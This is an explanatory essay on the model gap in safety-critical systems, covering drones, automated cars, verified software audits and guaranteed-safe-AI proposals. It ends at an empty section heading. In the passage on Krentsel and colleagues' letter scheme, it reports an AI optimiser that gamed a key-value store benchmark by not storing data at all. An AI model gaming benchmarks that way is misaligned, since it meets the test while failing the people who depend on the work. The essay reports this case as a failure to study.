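# The model gap: why validating safety-critical AI systems is harder than verifying them

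## What the model gap is

The model gap is the difference between the model on which a safety claim rests and the real system in its real surroundings. A model is a description of the system and its surroundings that engineers use for proof or simulation, such as a set of equations for how a car brakes or a virtual street with virtual pedestrians. Engineers need models because they cannot test a car, drone or robot in every situation it will meet. But a proof or simulated test gives a result about the model, and the real machine may behave differently.

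*Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni, 2026) gives the example of a Crazyflie, an open-source nano drone that has to fly through an apartment by following the walls while staying at least 200 mm from them. Its developers assumed that the forward range sensor would detect the wall in time, that the drone's estimate of its distance from the wall would be accurate enough for the controller to keep clear, and that any obstacle the drone detected would trigger an avoidance manoeuvre. They built these assumptions into both the control software and the simulation models. In operation, the drone repeatedly hit the wall.

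The developers found no fault in the program, but the assumption about the distance estimate failed. In the incident that Di Placido and colleagues describe, the localisation system reported 210 mm when the true distance was 190 mm. The controller carried on, as its design required, because the estimate left 10 mm to spare when the drone was already 10 mm too close. The recorded traces show the controller keeping the required distance according to its estimate while the true distance shrank until the drone crashed.

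The suggested fix is to include the error in the model by treating the reported distance as a range and keeping a greater distance when the error grows. With an error of 20 mm, the drone would have to keep a reported distance of 220 mm to guarantee a real distance of at least 200 mm. This illustration uses only one set of distances, so we can't estimate a failure rate from it, but it isolates the problem well.

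### Verification and validation

The Crazyflie is a cyber-physical system, one in which software senses and acts on physical processes. Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term around 2006, and *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2015) applies it to systems including cars, aircraft, medical devices and power generation. Such systems usually contain a feedback loop in which the software moves the machine and the movement changes what the sensors pick up next. An error in the model therefore usually grows. *Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots that learn from simulated data, says the closed loop amplifies a gap of any kind.

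Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements under a stated model. Validation means showing that those requirements and that model fit the real purpose and the real world. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed verification as the question "Are we building the product right?", to which the Crazyflie's developers could have answered yes, and validation as the question "Are we building the right product?"

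Boehm's second question is mostly about what users need. People who build simulators, which run a model forward on a computer to see what it predicts, use "validation" to mean checking that a simulator reproduces the real system accurately enough for its intended use. A safety case needs both checks, since a machine can do harm because somebody wrote down the wrong requirement or had the wrong picture of the world.

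Validation is harder than verification because one side of the comparison is something nobody can write down completely, such as a public road or what society expects of a driverless car. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) explains that in verification, people can at least in principle write down both sides completely, such as a program and its specification. Manufacturers limit the problem of validation by declaring an operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which they intend an automated system to operate. But even a domain like "German highways in daytime" leaves endless possible interactions.

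### Three gaps, and the one a proof can close

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a scheme of six letters that makes these distinctions easier to handle. The paper is about software that AI agents produce, but the letters apply easily to drones.

| Letter | Meaning | For the Crazyflie |
|---|---|---|
| R | Requirements: the recorded rules for acceptable behaviour | Keep at least 200 mm from the wall |
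| I | Intent: what the responsible people want | Get through the apartment without hitting anything |
| M | Environment model: the conditions that the evaluation assumes | A world in which the reported distance is accurate |
| W | The real world | An apartment in which the report can be 20 mm out |
| P | Implementation: the code and its configuration | The wall-following controller |
| E | Evaluator: the procedure that accepts or rejects P | Simulated flights |

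A developer, human or machine, revises P until

E(P, R, M) = pass.

R and M stay fixed throughout. The developer wants to know whether P satisfies I in W, but the formula contains neither I nor W.

The requirement gap is the difference between the written requirements (R) and what the responsible people want (I). The model gap is the difference between M and W. An example from Krentsel and colleagues contains both. Developers asked an AI optimiser to speed up a key-value store, a program that keeps pieces of data under names and returns them on request. The optimiser achieved about six times the throughput by not storing the data at all, because the benchmark's values were predictable and the program could regenerate them on demand. Nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever its users put into it (a requirement gap), and the test data were predictable, whereas real data are arbitrary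 (a model gap). Fixing one gap would not have fixed the other.

There is also an evaluation gap, which occurs when E accepts P even though P violates R in a situation that M does include. If the Crazyflie's simulator had included localisation errors of 20 mm, but the developers had never run a flight in which one occurred near a wall, the model would have been right but the testing insufficient.

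A proof closes the evaluation gap if the proof system is sound and the software that checks the proof is correct. For a fixed R and M, it covers every execution that M allows, whereas a test suite covers only those that somebody ran. A proof does not close the other two gaps, and Krentsel and colleagues argue that no procedure can certify either of them closed in an open and changing world. A mathematician could have correctly proved that the Crazyflie's controller keeps 200 mm from the wall whenever the reported distance equals the true one, and the drone would still have crashed.

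What carries a theorem over to the machine is a set of assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write this as a formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model; x is material from the design stage, such as training data; w is the real system; e is the environment it meets; and u is all four together. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model satisfies the abstract guarantee Ĝ, and the assumption A holds of model and world together, then the real system satisfies the real guarantee G. If A fails, Ĝ remains true of m and x, but nothing follows about w. One example of A is that there is no distribution shift, meaning the system meets the same conditions its data came from. Later sections use "conformance" to mean a precise relation between model and system that lets stated properties carry over in this way.

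### What the model has to describe

For a program that runs in a data centre, M mainly covers inputs, workloads and the behaviour of other services. For a cyber-physical system, it has to cover more. In *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2019), the software's context consists of the electronic hardware that runs it, the physical process under control, and the other systems and people involved. A safety claim needs a model of each, and any of these models can be wrong. The examples below come from *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), except the computing hardware example, which is Lee's.

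- The physical plant (control engineers' word for the machine or process under control): simulators rarely include the battery, whose voltage drops under load, so the real motors deliver less torque than the simulated ones.
- Sensors: many simulators add random noise of a fixed size, while a real depth camera becomes less certain with distance and loses data at the edges of objects.
- Actuators: a simulated motor typically responds at once and in proportion to the command, and a real one lags.
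- Computing hardware: a program's text implies that a stored value stays put, yet an alpha particle can flip a bit in memory.
- Human operators: a simulated person follows a preset pattern with a few basic reactions, where a real person responds to context and is sometimes irrational.

These mismatches are not equally serious. Lee points out that modern chips follow their digital models very closely, performing the same logical function billions of times a second for years. One reason is that engineers often start with the model and build the physical thing to match it. A manufacturer can test a chip against its design and not ship it if it doesn't match. That option doesn't exist for wind or pedestrians, which the model has to match. The route from design to chip still has weak points. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), on fault tolerance in cyber-physical systems, finds that few approaches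 offer an unbroken chain of evidence from the specification, through generated code and handwritten firmware, to what the compiled program does on real hardware.

Researchers do not always state what they assume about these parts. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and run-time assurance, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They sorted the assumptions into 14 kinds, including physical dynamics, sensing, actuation, timing and human behaviour. Assumptions about sensing and perception were often too vague to check, and the papers rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks explicitly. The sample left out research on human interaction with such systems, so it probably understates how much depends on assumptions about people.

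### Models written by hand and models fitted to data

An engineer can write a model by hand, starting from physics and adding assumptions about what to leave out. Such a model can be wrong because its parameters are inaccurate or because it lacks a mechanism, as *Physical AI* explains for simulated dynamics. Adding detail does not always help. Lee gives the example of two rigid objects colliding, which in reality involves local deformation, damping and sound waves in the material. Researchers have modelled all of these, but the parameters are so uncertain that a much simpler model may predict the outcome just as well.

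The alternative is to record how the real system behaves and fit a model to the recordings. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) cites a precise result from control theory for one such technique, kernel extended dynamic mode decomposition. If the real system is smooth enough and its response to control has a suitably simple form, the fitted model's proportional error can be made as small as desired on any bounded region with sufficient data. The result does not apply outside that region. The same worry extends to world models, which are large generative models that learn how an environment behaves from video and interaction. Krentsel and colleagues think world models really help narrow the gap for machines that act in the physical world, but somebody still has to check a learned M against reality.

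Many models combine hand-written equations with measured data. Aljalbout and colleagues describe system identification, in which engineers keep the equations and use measurements to set the parameters, and residual models, in which a neural network learns to correct what the equations get wrong. One group they cite added a network to a standard aerodynamic model of a quadrotor to supply the forces that the model missed at high speed. For validation, Poddey and colleagues treat the gap that comes from generalising over observations as comparable to the one that comes from reasoning down from principles. A model's origin still affects where to look for errors, which may come from what the author left out of a hand-written model or from cases that a fitted model's data didn't cover.

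A fitted model is easy to confuse with a learned component. A learned component is a part of the system itself, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from data. For example, the network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images is a learned component and belongs to P. A network that predicts how the car will skid on ice, for use in a simulator, is a fitted model and belongs to M.

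### Other names for the gap

"Model gap" is Krentsel and colleagues' term and is not standard. Roboticists and people who test automated cars mostly say "reality gap", and *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) treats "sim-to-real gap" as another name for the same thing. Both expressions normally refer to simulators, but a proof can have a model gap even when no simulator is involved. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) mapped 235 studies and found the vocabulary inconsistent. "Fidelity", "realism" and "validity" overlap with "reality gap", and may refer to a sensor signal in one study and a traffic scenario in another. The paper also points out that the gap misleads in both directions. A simulator that is easier on the system than reality gives false confidence, and one that is harder gives false alarms, which send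 engineers looking for defects that exist only in the simulator.

Even "reality gap" means two things. For Aljalbout and colleagues it is a difference between environments. They measure the part that concerns motion by taking states s and actions a from the real world and averaging the divergence D between what simulator and reality do next:

G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

They distinguish this from the performance gap, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the average score that a control policy π achieves. Di Placido and colleagues use "reality gap" for the difference between expected and observed behaviour, which is closer to the performance gap. The distinction matters because a cautious controller may perform well in reality even if the simulator is poor. But an average score is a poor measure of safety, because a drone can score as well in the apartment as in simulation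 and still hit the wall on a few flights.

*Physical AI* uses the term even more broadly and divides the reality gap into four: dynamics, observation, distribution (the training data do not cover what the robot encounters) and objective. The objective gap appears when a result that counts as success in simulation would be a failure in reality. For example, a robot may succeed in simulation by pushing a part in to the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. This is close to what Krentsel and colleagues would call a requirement gap.

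Control engineers use the terms "model-plant mismatch" and "plant-model mismatch". In *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, the plant follows a function g and the controller's model is a function f. The mismatch is the size of f(x, u) − g(x, u) for a state x and a control input u, and it may be larger at some states than at others. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) instead compares the model's predicted outputs over time with the system's actual outputs. Both definitions are narrower than the model gap because they concern the machine's behaviour and leave out, for example, whether the model contains the right pedestrians.

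Poddey and colleagues use a broader term, "deductive gap", which covers both the requirement gap and the model gap. They say that every step from a product idea to a finished machine replaces a fuller description with a reduced one, and that each replacement depends on assumptions that may be false. These steps include writing down the requirements, choosing which features of the road to consider, and turning a specification into code.

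## Why a proof cannot establish that its model is right

Anyone who proves a controller safe has assumed that the model behind the proof is right. Nobody can prove that assumption for a machine that works on a public road or in somebody's flat, even with a computer that could find any proof instantly.

### The argument step by step

In the letters of the previous section, a proof about the implementation P and the environment model M establishes this:

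Every execution of P that M allows satisfies the requirements R.

The developer wants the same sentence with the real world W in place of M. Getting there takes a further claim, which we can call the bridging claim:

Every execution of P that can occur in W is one that M allows.

As Krentsel and colleagues argue, reasoning within M alone cannot establish the bridging claim, because that claim concerns what M omits or misrepresents. The axioms of M describe M, so nothing that follows from them reveals what M lacks.

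A developer may respond by enlarging the model. The fix suggested for the Crazyflie does this by allowing for an error of up to 20 mm in the reported distance. To justify this limit, the developers could write a bigger model, M′, which includes the range sensor, the lighting and the battery, and prove the limit from M′. This traces one assumption back to others that may be easier to check. But the proof now depends on M′ being right about lighting and batteries, which requires a new bridging claim between M′ and W. The developers also can't keep enlarging the model for ever. Gleirscher and colleagues recall Bonini's paradox, the observation that a model which gains enough detail becomes as hard to understand as the thing it describes.

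Another response is to skip the model and test P in the world. Krentsel and colleagues argue that this can narrow the gap but cannot certify that it is closed, because the conditions that matter are often too numerous, slow, costly or dangerous to try, and some are unknown at the time of the test.

The world also changes after the tests end, sometimes because of the machine itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of human drivers who get used to automated cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. A safety record from the earlier, more cautious period would then no longer reflect conditions on the road.

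### Smith and the moonrise

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made this argument four decades ago in a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. On 5 October 1960, radar signals reflecting off the rising moon caused the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland to report a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officials who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report, partly because the system was new and partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

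Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that there is no reason to think a proof of the warning program's correctness would have prevented the false alarm. A proof of correctness shows that a program meets its specification, but people write both in terms of the same model. In 1960 that model did not include radar echoes from the moon, so the program could have met its specification and still raised the alarm.

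Smith draws the computer, the model and the world as three boxes in a row. Logicians have a precise mathematical theory of how descriptions relate to models, and program verification grew out of it. Smith says there was no theory of how models relate to the world, and no agreement on what one would look like. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call what they prove "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

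The paper gives the example of a program meant to split a number C into factors A and B. The specification requires only that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, and a valid proof shows that it meets the specification. The developer can fix this requirement gap by excluding 1 as a factor. Smith thinks such proofs are still useful, because writing one forces people to be explicit about their model and reveals many bugs.

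Smith argues that a model has to leave out nearly everything, or nobody could compute with it, so the error at Thule need not mean the designers were careless. Some traffic lights detect waiting vehicles by the metal in them, and bicycles often don't contain enough. Smith also once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the lights changed, because the timing assumed faster traffic. Designers could add bicycles and tractors to the model, but the lights will always affect whatever is really in the junction, including things the model still leaves out. Simulations, too, test only the left-hand side of the diagram.

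### Fetzer and the replies

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, held that deductive proof suits algorithms, which are logical structures, but not programs, which are causal models of those structures. In his view, verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the resulting dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). According to Barwise, Fetzer reasoned that a computer is a complex causal system, and that people know such systems only through experience, which always leaves some uncertainty.

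Angry letters followed. In one of them, *Editorial Process Verification*, the complaint was that nobody in the field claims an absolute guarantee in the first place. Other replies, which Barwise describes, went further into the substance:

- Bevier, M. K. Smith and Young argued that if engineers analyse hardware finely enough, down to single logic gates, very little separates the physical gate from its Boolean function. To deny that the mathematics tells us anything about the gate would be to deny that physical science is possible.
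- Dobson and Randell blamed both sides. Verifiers had oversold their work, and Fetzer had confused the reasons why a program works with the evidence people have for believing that it will. In their view, "this program will execute correctly" is a hypothesis that tests can refute and no proof can establish.

Barwise thought both camps kept confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models, a mistake he called the Fallacy of Identification. A letter from the mathematician Richard Dudley led to an unplanned example. Barwise had quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare's famous claim that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it. Dudley pointed out that the quotation omitted the words "in any given environment" after "executing it". The omission matters because most of the model gap lies in the environment. Barwise replied that restoring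 the words left the ambiguity in place, because computer scientists use "environment" both for the physical surroundings and for a mathematical object representing them.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, refutes Fetzer's argument if it is read as claiming that nobody can ever verify a real program. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program satisfies it, and one step of logic proves this, even for a real program on real hardware. The refutation works, however, because such a specification excludes nothing that could happen in the world. Proving that a drone stays 200 mm from a wall requires assumptions about drones and walls. Fetzer's position was also milder than the claim Ladkin refutes. In a later online exchange, Fetzer insisted on having always accepted that program verification can exist as a branch of applied mathematics.

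Barwise accepted that too, and added a distinction that matters more for cars and drones than the rest of the dispute does. Models of computers are better than average, because people built the computers and understand them well, but models of a computer's surroundings and users are far worse. Barwise thought modelling a user was much harder than modelling the solar system, since a good model might have to include what the user believes about the program, what they want from it, and how quickly they can use a mouse.

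### Correct predictions do not prove a model

Deduction can't show that a model matches the world. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that observation can't verify a numerical model of a natural system either. By "verify" they mean "show to be true". Natural systems are never closed, so something outside the model can always influence them. More than one model can also fit the same observations. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent: "if M is right, we will see O; we see O; therefore M is right". Two errors in a model may cancel out over the period of the observations and stop doing so later. In their view, good predictions do confirm a model, but only ever partially.

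An added danger in engineering is that the people who choose the tests usually have the same picture of the world as the people who built the model. A team that never thought about reflections from wet roads will leave them out of both the model and the tests. The system will then pass, which looks like evidence that the model was complete. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it worse than having no evidence, since missing evidence at least leaves people doubtful. They also describe systems that are safe by luck. Such a system doesn't behave as its developers believe but happens to do no unacceptable harm, so every test seems to support the mistaken belief until conditions change.

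Their analysis explains why the gap is hard to close at any single stage of development. They treat a system's purpose, context and technical realisation as interdependent. For example, metal structures beside a road matter if the car has radar, while heat radiation probably matters only if the car has a sensor that heat could disturb. So the developers can't list everything relevant about the road before they design the car, because the list depends on the design. If an early simplification leaves out something that matters, later refinement can't restore it, since each step works only from the description that the previous step produced, and somebody has to go back to the step where it was lost.

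Poddey and colleagues imagine an omniscient observer who could sort every possible combination of purpose, context and realisation into valid and invalid. If the boundary between the two were written down, validation would become verification. No such boundary is available, so they give up on perfect validity and aim for a system without unreasonable risk, whose makers keep checking its assumptions after release.

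### Models by hand and models from data

The argument applies to every model, but the trouble it causes depends on how people made the model. Someone who writes equations for a braking car has to state a friction coefficient and a reaction time, and a reviewer can read those assumptions and dispute them. But the reviewer can't read an assumption the author never realized they were making, as happened with the moon at Thule.

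In a model fitted to data, or in a learned component, even the assumptions that somebody made are hard to find. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that the data are in effect the learned component's specification. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety then depends on a smoothness assumption, which is that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. This assumption isn't written anywhere in the code. The training data may also contain patterns that nobody intended. The report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

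Perception is particularly difficult to handle in a proof. To prove that a car brakes for pedestrians, an engineer needs a premise about the network that looks for them in camera images, roughly "whenever a pedestrian is within 40 metres, the network reports one". To prove that premise, the engineer needs a description of all the images the camera could produce of a street with a pedestrian in it, including in rain, at dusk, or when the pedestrian has an umbrella or is half hidden behind a van. Nobody has a tractable description of that set. The National Academies ask how one would even specify that there is a car in an image.

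Researchers have therefore proved a narrower claim, that the network's output for a particular recorded image stays the same under any pixel change below a certain size. The proof is mathematically sound, but a pedestrian opening an umbrella changes the pixels by far more than that. The methods also don't scale to large networks, according to the National Academies. Because of these limits, engineers in practice rely on testing.

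Engineers can add a novelty detector, a component that raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. This helps, but the detector has the same weakness. A network learns to represent only the features it needed in training, so the detector will miss a new object that differs from familiar ones only in other respects. Engineers estimate the detector's error rate using novel objects held back from training, which assumes that those objects are typical of the novel objects the system will encounter in use. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

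Hand-written models are not necessarily safer than fitted ones. A hand-written model of a busy street leaves out so much that a fitted one will often predict better. But a reviewer looking for errors can test the explicit assumptions in a hand-written model, whereas with a fitted model they first have to work out which assumptions are implicit in the data.

### What a clean record can establish

If people can't prove that the model is right, they might instead drive the car for long enough that the question no longer matters. We can calculate how long that would take.

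Suppose each trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record, so it solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if an automated car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. They are right to say "probably", because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without an intervention. At 95% confidence, the upper bound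 is three failures per million miles.

Deaths on the road are much rarer than interventions. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock started from the American figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, the required distance is

n ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles,

all of them without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. If one fatal crash happened along the way, the same method would require about 435 million miles in all.

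Those figures are optimistic because they assume that every mile is drawn from the same distribution. A software update changes the car, and a new city changes the roads it drives on. Miles driven with the old software no longer count without some argument that the update was harmless. The statistical approach therefore also needs a bridging claim, that future miles will resemble past ones, and this claim is itself a model of the world. Simulated miles are easier to accumulate, but 275 million of them would bound the death rate only in the simulator.

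Redundancy can greatly reduce the testing a system needs, but only if its components fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in n cases, and do so independently, both fail together at most once in n² cases. On that assumption, a camera system and a laser system that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 would both miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. Testing each of them to its own standard takes about 30,000 trials without a miss, whereas testing the pair directly would take 300 million. But fog can blind both at once, and testing each component separately does not show that their failures are independent.

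### Where the gap can close

Some model gaps can be closed. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that takes two numbers from 0 to 255 and must output (x + y) mod 256. M can include all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. If everyone agrees that only this property under fixed Boolean rules matters, a proof is conclusive and nothing remains outside M.

Much here depends on the agreement. Krentsel and colleagues say that the certificate covers only the stated property, and that timing, power consumption, heat tolerance and behaviour under faults would each require extending R and M, which could introduce new gaps. Pure mathematics is the extreme case, because when a computer checks a proof in a formal system, that system is the relevant world, so there is no separate W that could differ from M.

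A wide range of cases lies between the adder and the motorway. Smith borrows the term "systematic domain" from the computer scientist Terry Winograd for an area whose relevant objects and relationships people have already defined clearly. His examples are warehouse inventories and the flight paths of arriving aircraft. Robot manufacturers can make a work area more like a systematic domain by fencing it off or keeping the lighting constant, which changes W to fit M, much as chip makers do.

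### Can a cautious model do the job?

Dalrymple and colleagues make the most ambitious case for proof in the open world. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", in which developers equip an AI system with a world model, a mathematical safety specification, and a verifier. The verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They recognise that the world model may be wrong, so they want it to allow, where feasible, for more than can really happen. Nobody can predict human behaviour accurately, so the model would contain a set of possible human actions, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe for each of them.

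"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models from level 0 to level 5. At level 0, there is no explicit model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, a model fully audited by human experts is at level 3, and a model formally verified against the basic laws of physics is at level 4. At level 5, no model is necessary because the specification holds in every possible world. Different parts of one system can have different levels. For example, engineers might model a sensor far more rigorously than a crowd.

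A more cautious model makes the bridging claim easier to believe, because a model that allows more behaviour is less likely to exclude what actually happens. But it also makes safety harder to prove. If the model allows any pedestrian on the pavement to step in front of the car at any moment, no car passing within two metres of one at 50 km/h is provably safe, and a controller can pass verification only by keeping the car parked. For the car to move, the engineers have to exclude some pedestrian behaviour from the model, which again relies on a claim about how people behave.

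Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough, and they give three answers.

One way to deal with a model that may be wrong is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that it certifies as safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This formula is correct, but a useful guarantee over many steps requires a very small ε. A controller that acts 100 times a second takes 360,000 steps in an hour, so with ε at one in a million the guarantee for an hour's driving is only about 70%. To guarantee an hour's safety to one part in a million, we would need evidence that the model goes wrong less than once in a million hours, which by the rule of three means about 3 million hours without an error. Checking a model's predictions does have an advantage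 over just counting crashes, because the model's smaller errors show up long before anybody gets hurt. But the proof can't supply ε, which has to come from observation.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a guarantee has to cover every course of events the system might set off, while a planner needs to be right about only one and can correct itself along the way.

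Their last answer is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model simply makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right, and it is a good reason to write models down, but it doesn't justify the word "guaranteed".

Critics doubt that anybody can build such models for the cases where they would matter most. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says one group of proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, and the proofs would need quantum chemistry as well. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of the point about biology. They write that even with a perfect model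 of physics, we would not know whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to find out by observation.

The disagreement is therefore partly about subject matter. Engineers already write models of aircraft controllers and robot arms that are good enough to support useful proofs. For a drug, a city street or an economy, the proposal depends on models that don't yet exist, and even if they did, somebody would still have to check them against the world.

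### Confidence without a certificate

By this argument, no one can certify before deployment that a model covers everything relevant in an open and changing world. Proofs about such systems still have value, and one model can still be better than another. A proof excludes every failure that the model can represent, so engineers have fewer failures to worry about. The next section examines failures in software that people had proved correct, which show what kinds of failure remain.

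Barwise argued that in applied mathematics generally, there is usually no way to prove that a model fits the world, but people can have a deep and justified conviction that it does, based mostly on the model's record of successful prediction. Bridge engineering is an example, since nobody has proved that its theory covers every river and every load. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that failure rates later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers gained a deeper theoretical understanding.

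## Failures found in systems that had been proved correct

Developers who prove a program correct still have to trust things they haven't proved, such as the operating system and the software that checks the proof. When researchers searched proved software for bugs, most of the ones they found were in these trusted parts or in their interfaces with the proved code.

### Three distributed systems

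A distributed system is a group of servers that work together over a network, often keeping copies of the same data so that one server can crash without any data being lost. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to program. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had written machine-checked proofs of the code. The team read the code and the specifications, and ran the systems while a tool disturbed the network and file system in ways an operating system permits, such as duplicating a packet or cutting a disk write short. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

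"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reported 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications, and three were in the tools that run the proofs.

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. Chapar's servers sent each other updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets, but the algorithms behind the proof required a reliable network. A duplicated packet could overwrite new data with old, so a user could see a reply but not the message it answered. This is a clear model gap, because M contained a reliable network and W did not.

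In one case, the verified code itself crashed. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server had to list the requests it had missed. The verified function that built this list called itself once for each entry and ran out of the memory that tracks such calls. The function was logically correct, but the proof didn't cover how much memory it would need.

One of the specification bugs was a requirement gap. IronFleet's server carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers confirmed the omission but didn't consider it a bug because, as they understood it, the guarantee they had proved did not include exactly-once execution.

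Other bugs were in the verification tools. If IronFleet's prover crashed, a script misread the output and reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something false. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. A proof closes the evaluation gap only if the software that checks it works.

The faulty interface parts were typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the code that the developers had to trust. That makes them a good place to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit for them, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

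### A verified compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, so a compiler bug can make a program behave incorrectly even if its source code was proved correct. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct output. The team compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code without warning at least once.

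Researchers found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, which prepares the source text for the verified stages. One bug affected the expression −1 <= (1 && x), which is always true because the part in brackets is either 0 or 1. CompCert's code returned false. The comparison should have been signed, because an unsigned comparison treats −1 as the largest number available.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction to reserve memory with the value −44,432, which doesn't fit in the instruction's 16-bit field. The description omitted the field's limit, on the assumption that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject values that were out of range. The assembler did reject them, so the error in the model of the hardware did no harm.

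After about six CPU-years of testing, Yang and colleagues had found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the stages that optimise the code. All the other compilers they tested had bugs there. They did report bugs in CompCert's front end, and CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to some of the operations that had gone wrong.

### How much the proofs helped

Defenders of verification can reply that these audits support their case. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs in the three verified systems and found none. They then sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and counted 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They explain that a verified component can fail only if its developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the tools that hides it.

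The comparison is rough, and Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts. The unverified systems had far more features and users, and eight of the 12 protocol bugs were in Cassandra, the largest of them. LogCabin, the unverified system closest in size to the verified prototypes, uses the same protocol as Verdi. It had one protocol bug and the prototypes had none, which is weak evidence.

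The compiler evidence is better, because Yang and colleagues used the same kind of test on every compiler. But Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, so CompCert's clean record doesn't cover them.

In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected that the comparison should be with systems checked by other techniques. Jones said the useful question is which technique produces the most reliable software for given resources. Neither study answers it, because neither compared costs. The results give good reason to think that proof removes bugs from the code it covers, but a manufacturer can't tell from them whether spending the same money on testing would have removed more.

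Audits also do not show how often a bug would matter in service. Researchers deliberately create the conditions that trigger a bug, but in service a server might fall 500,000 requests behind every month or never. Where bugs are found also depends partly on where people look. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the operating system and the hardware from their study, so they could not have found bugs there. The audited programs also dealt mostly with other software, whereas a car has to deal with roads and people. Evidence of how systems fail in those conditions comes from accident investigations.

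### Networks proved correct in the wrong arithmetic

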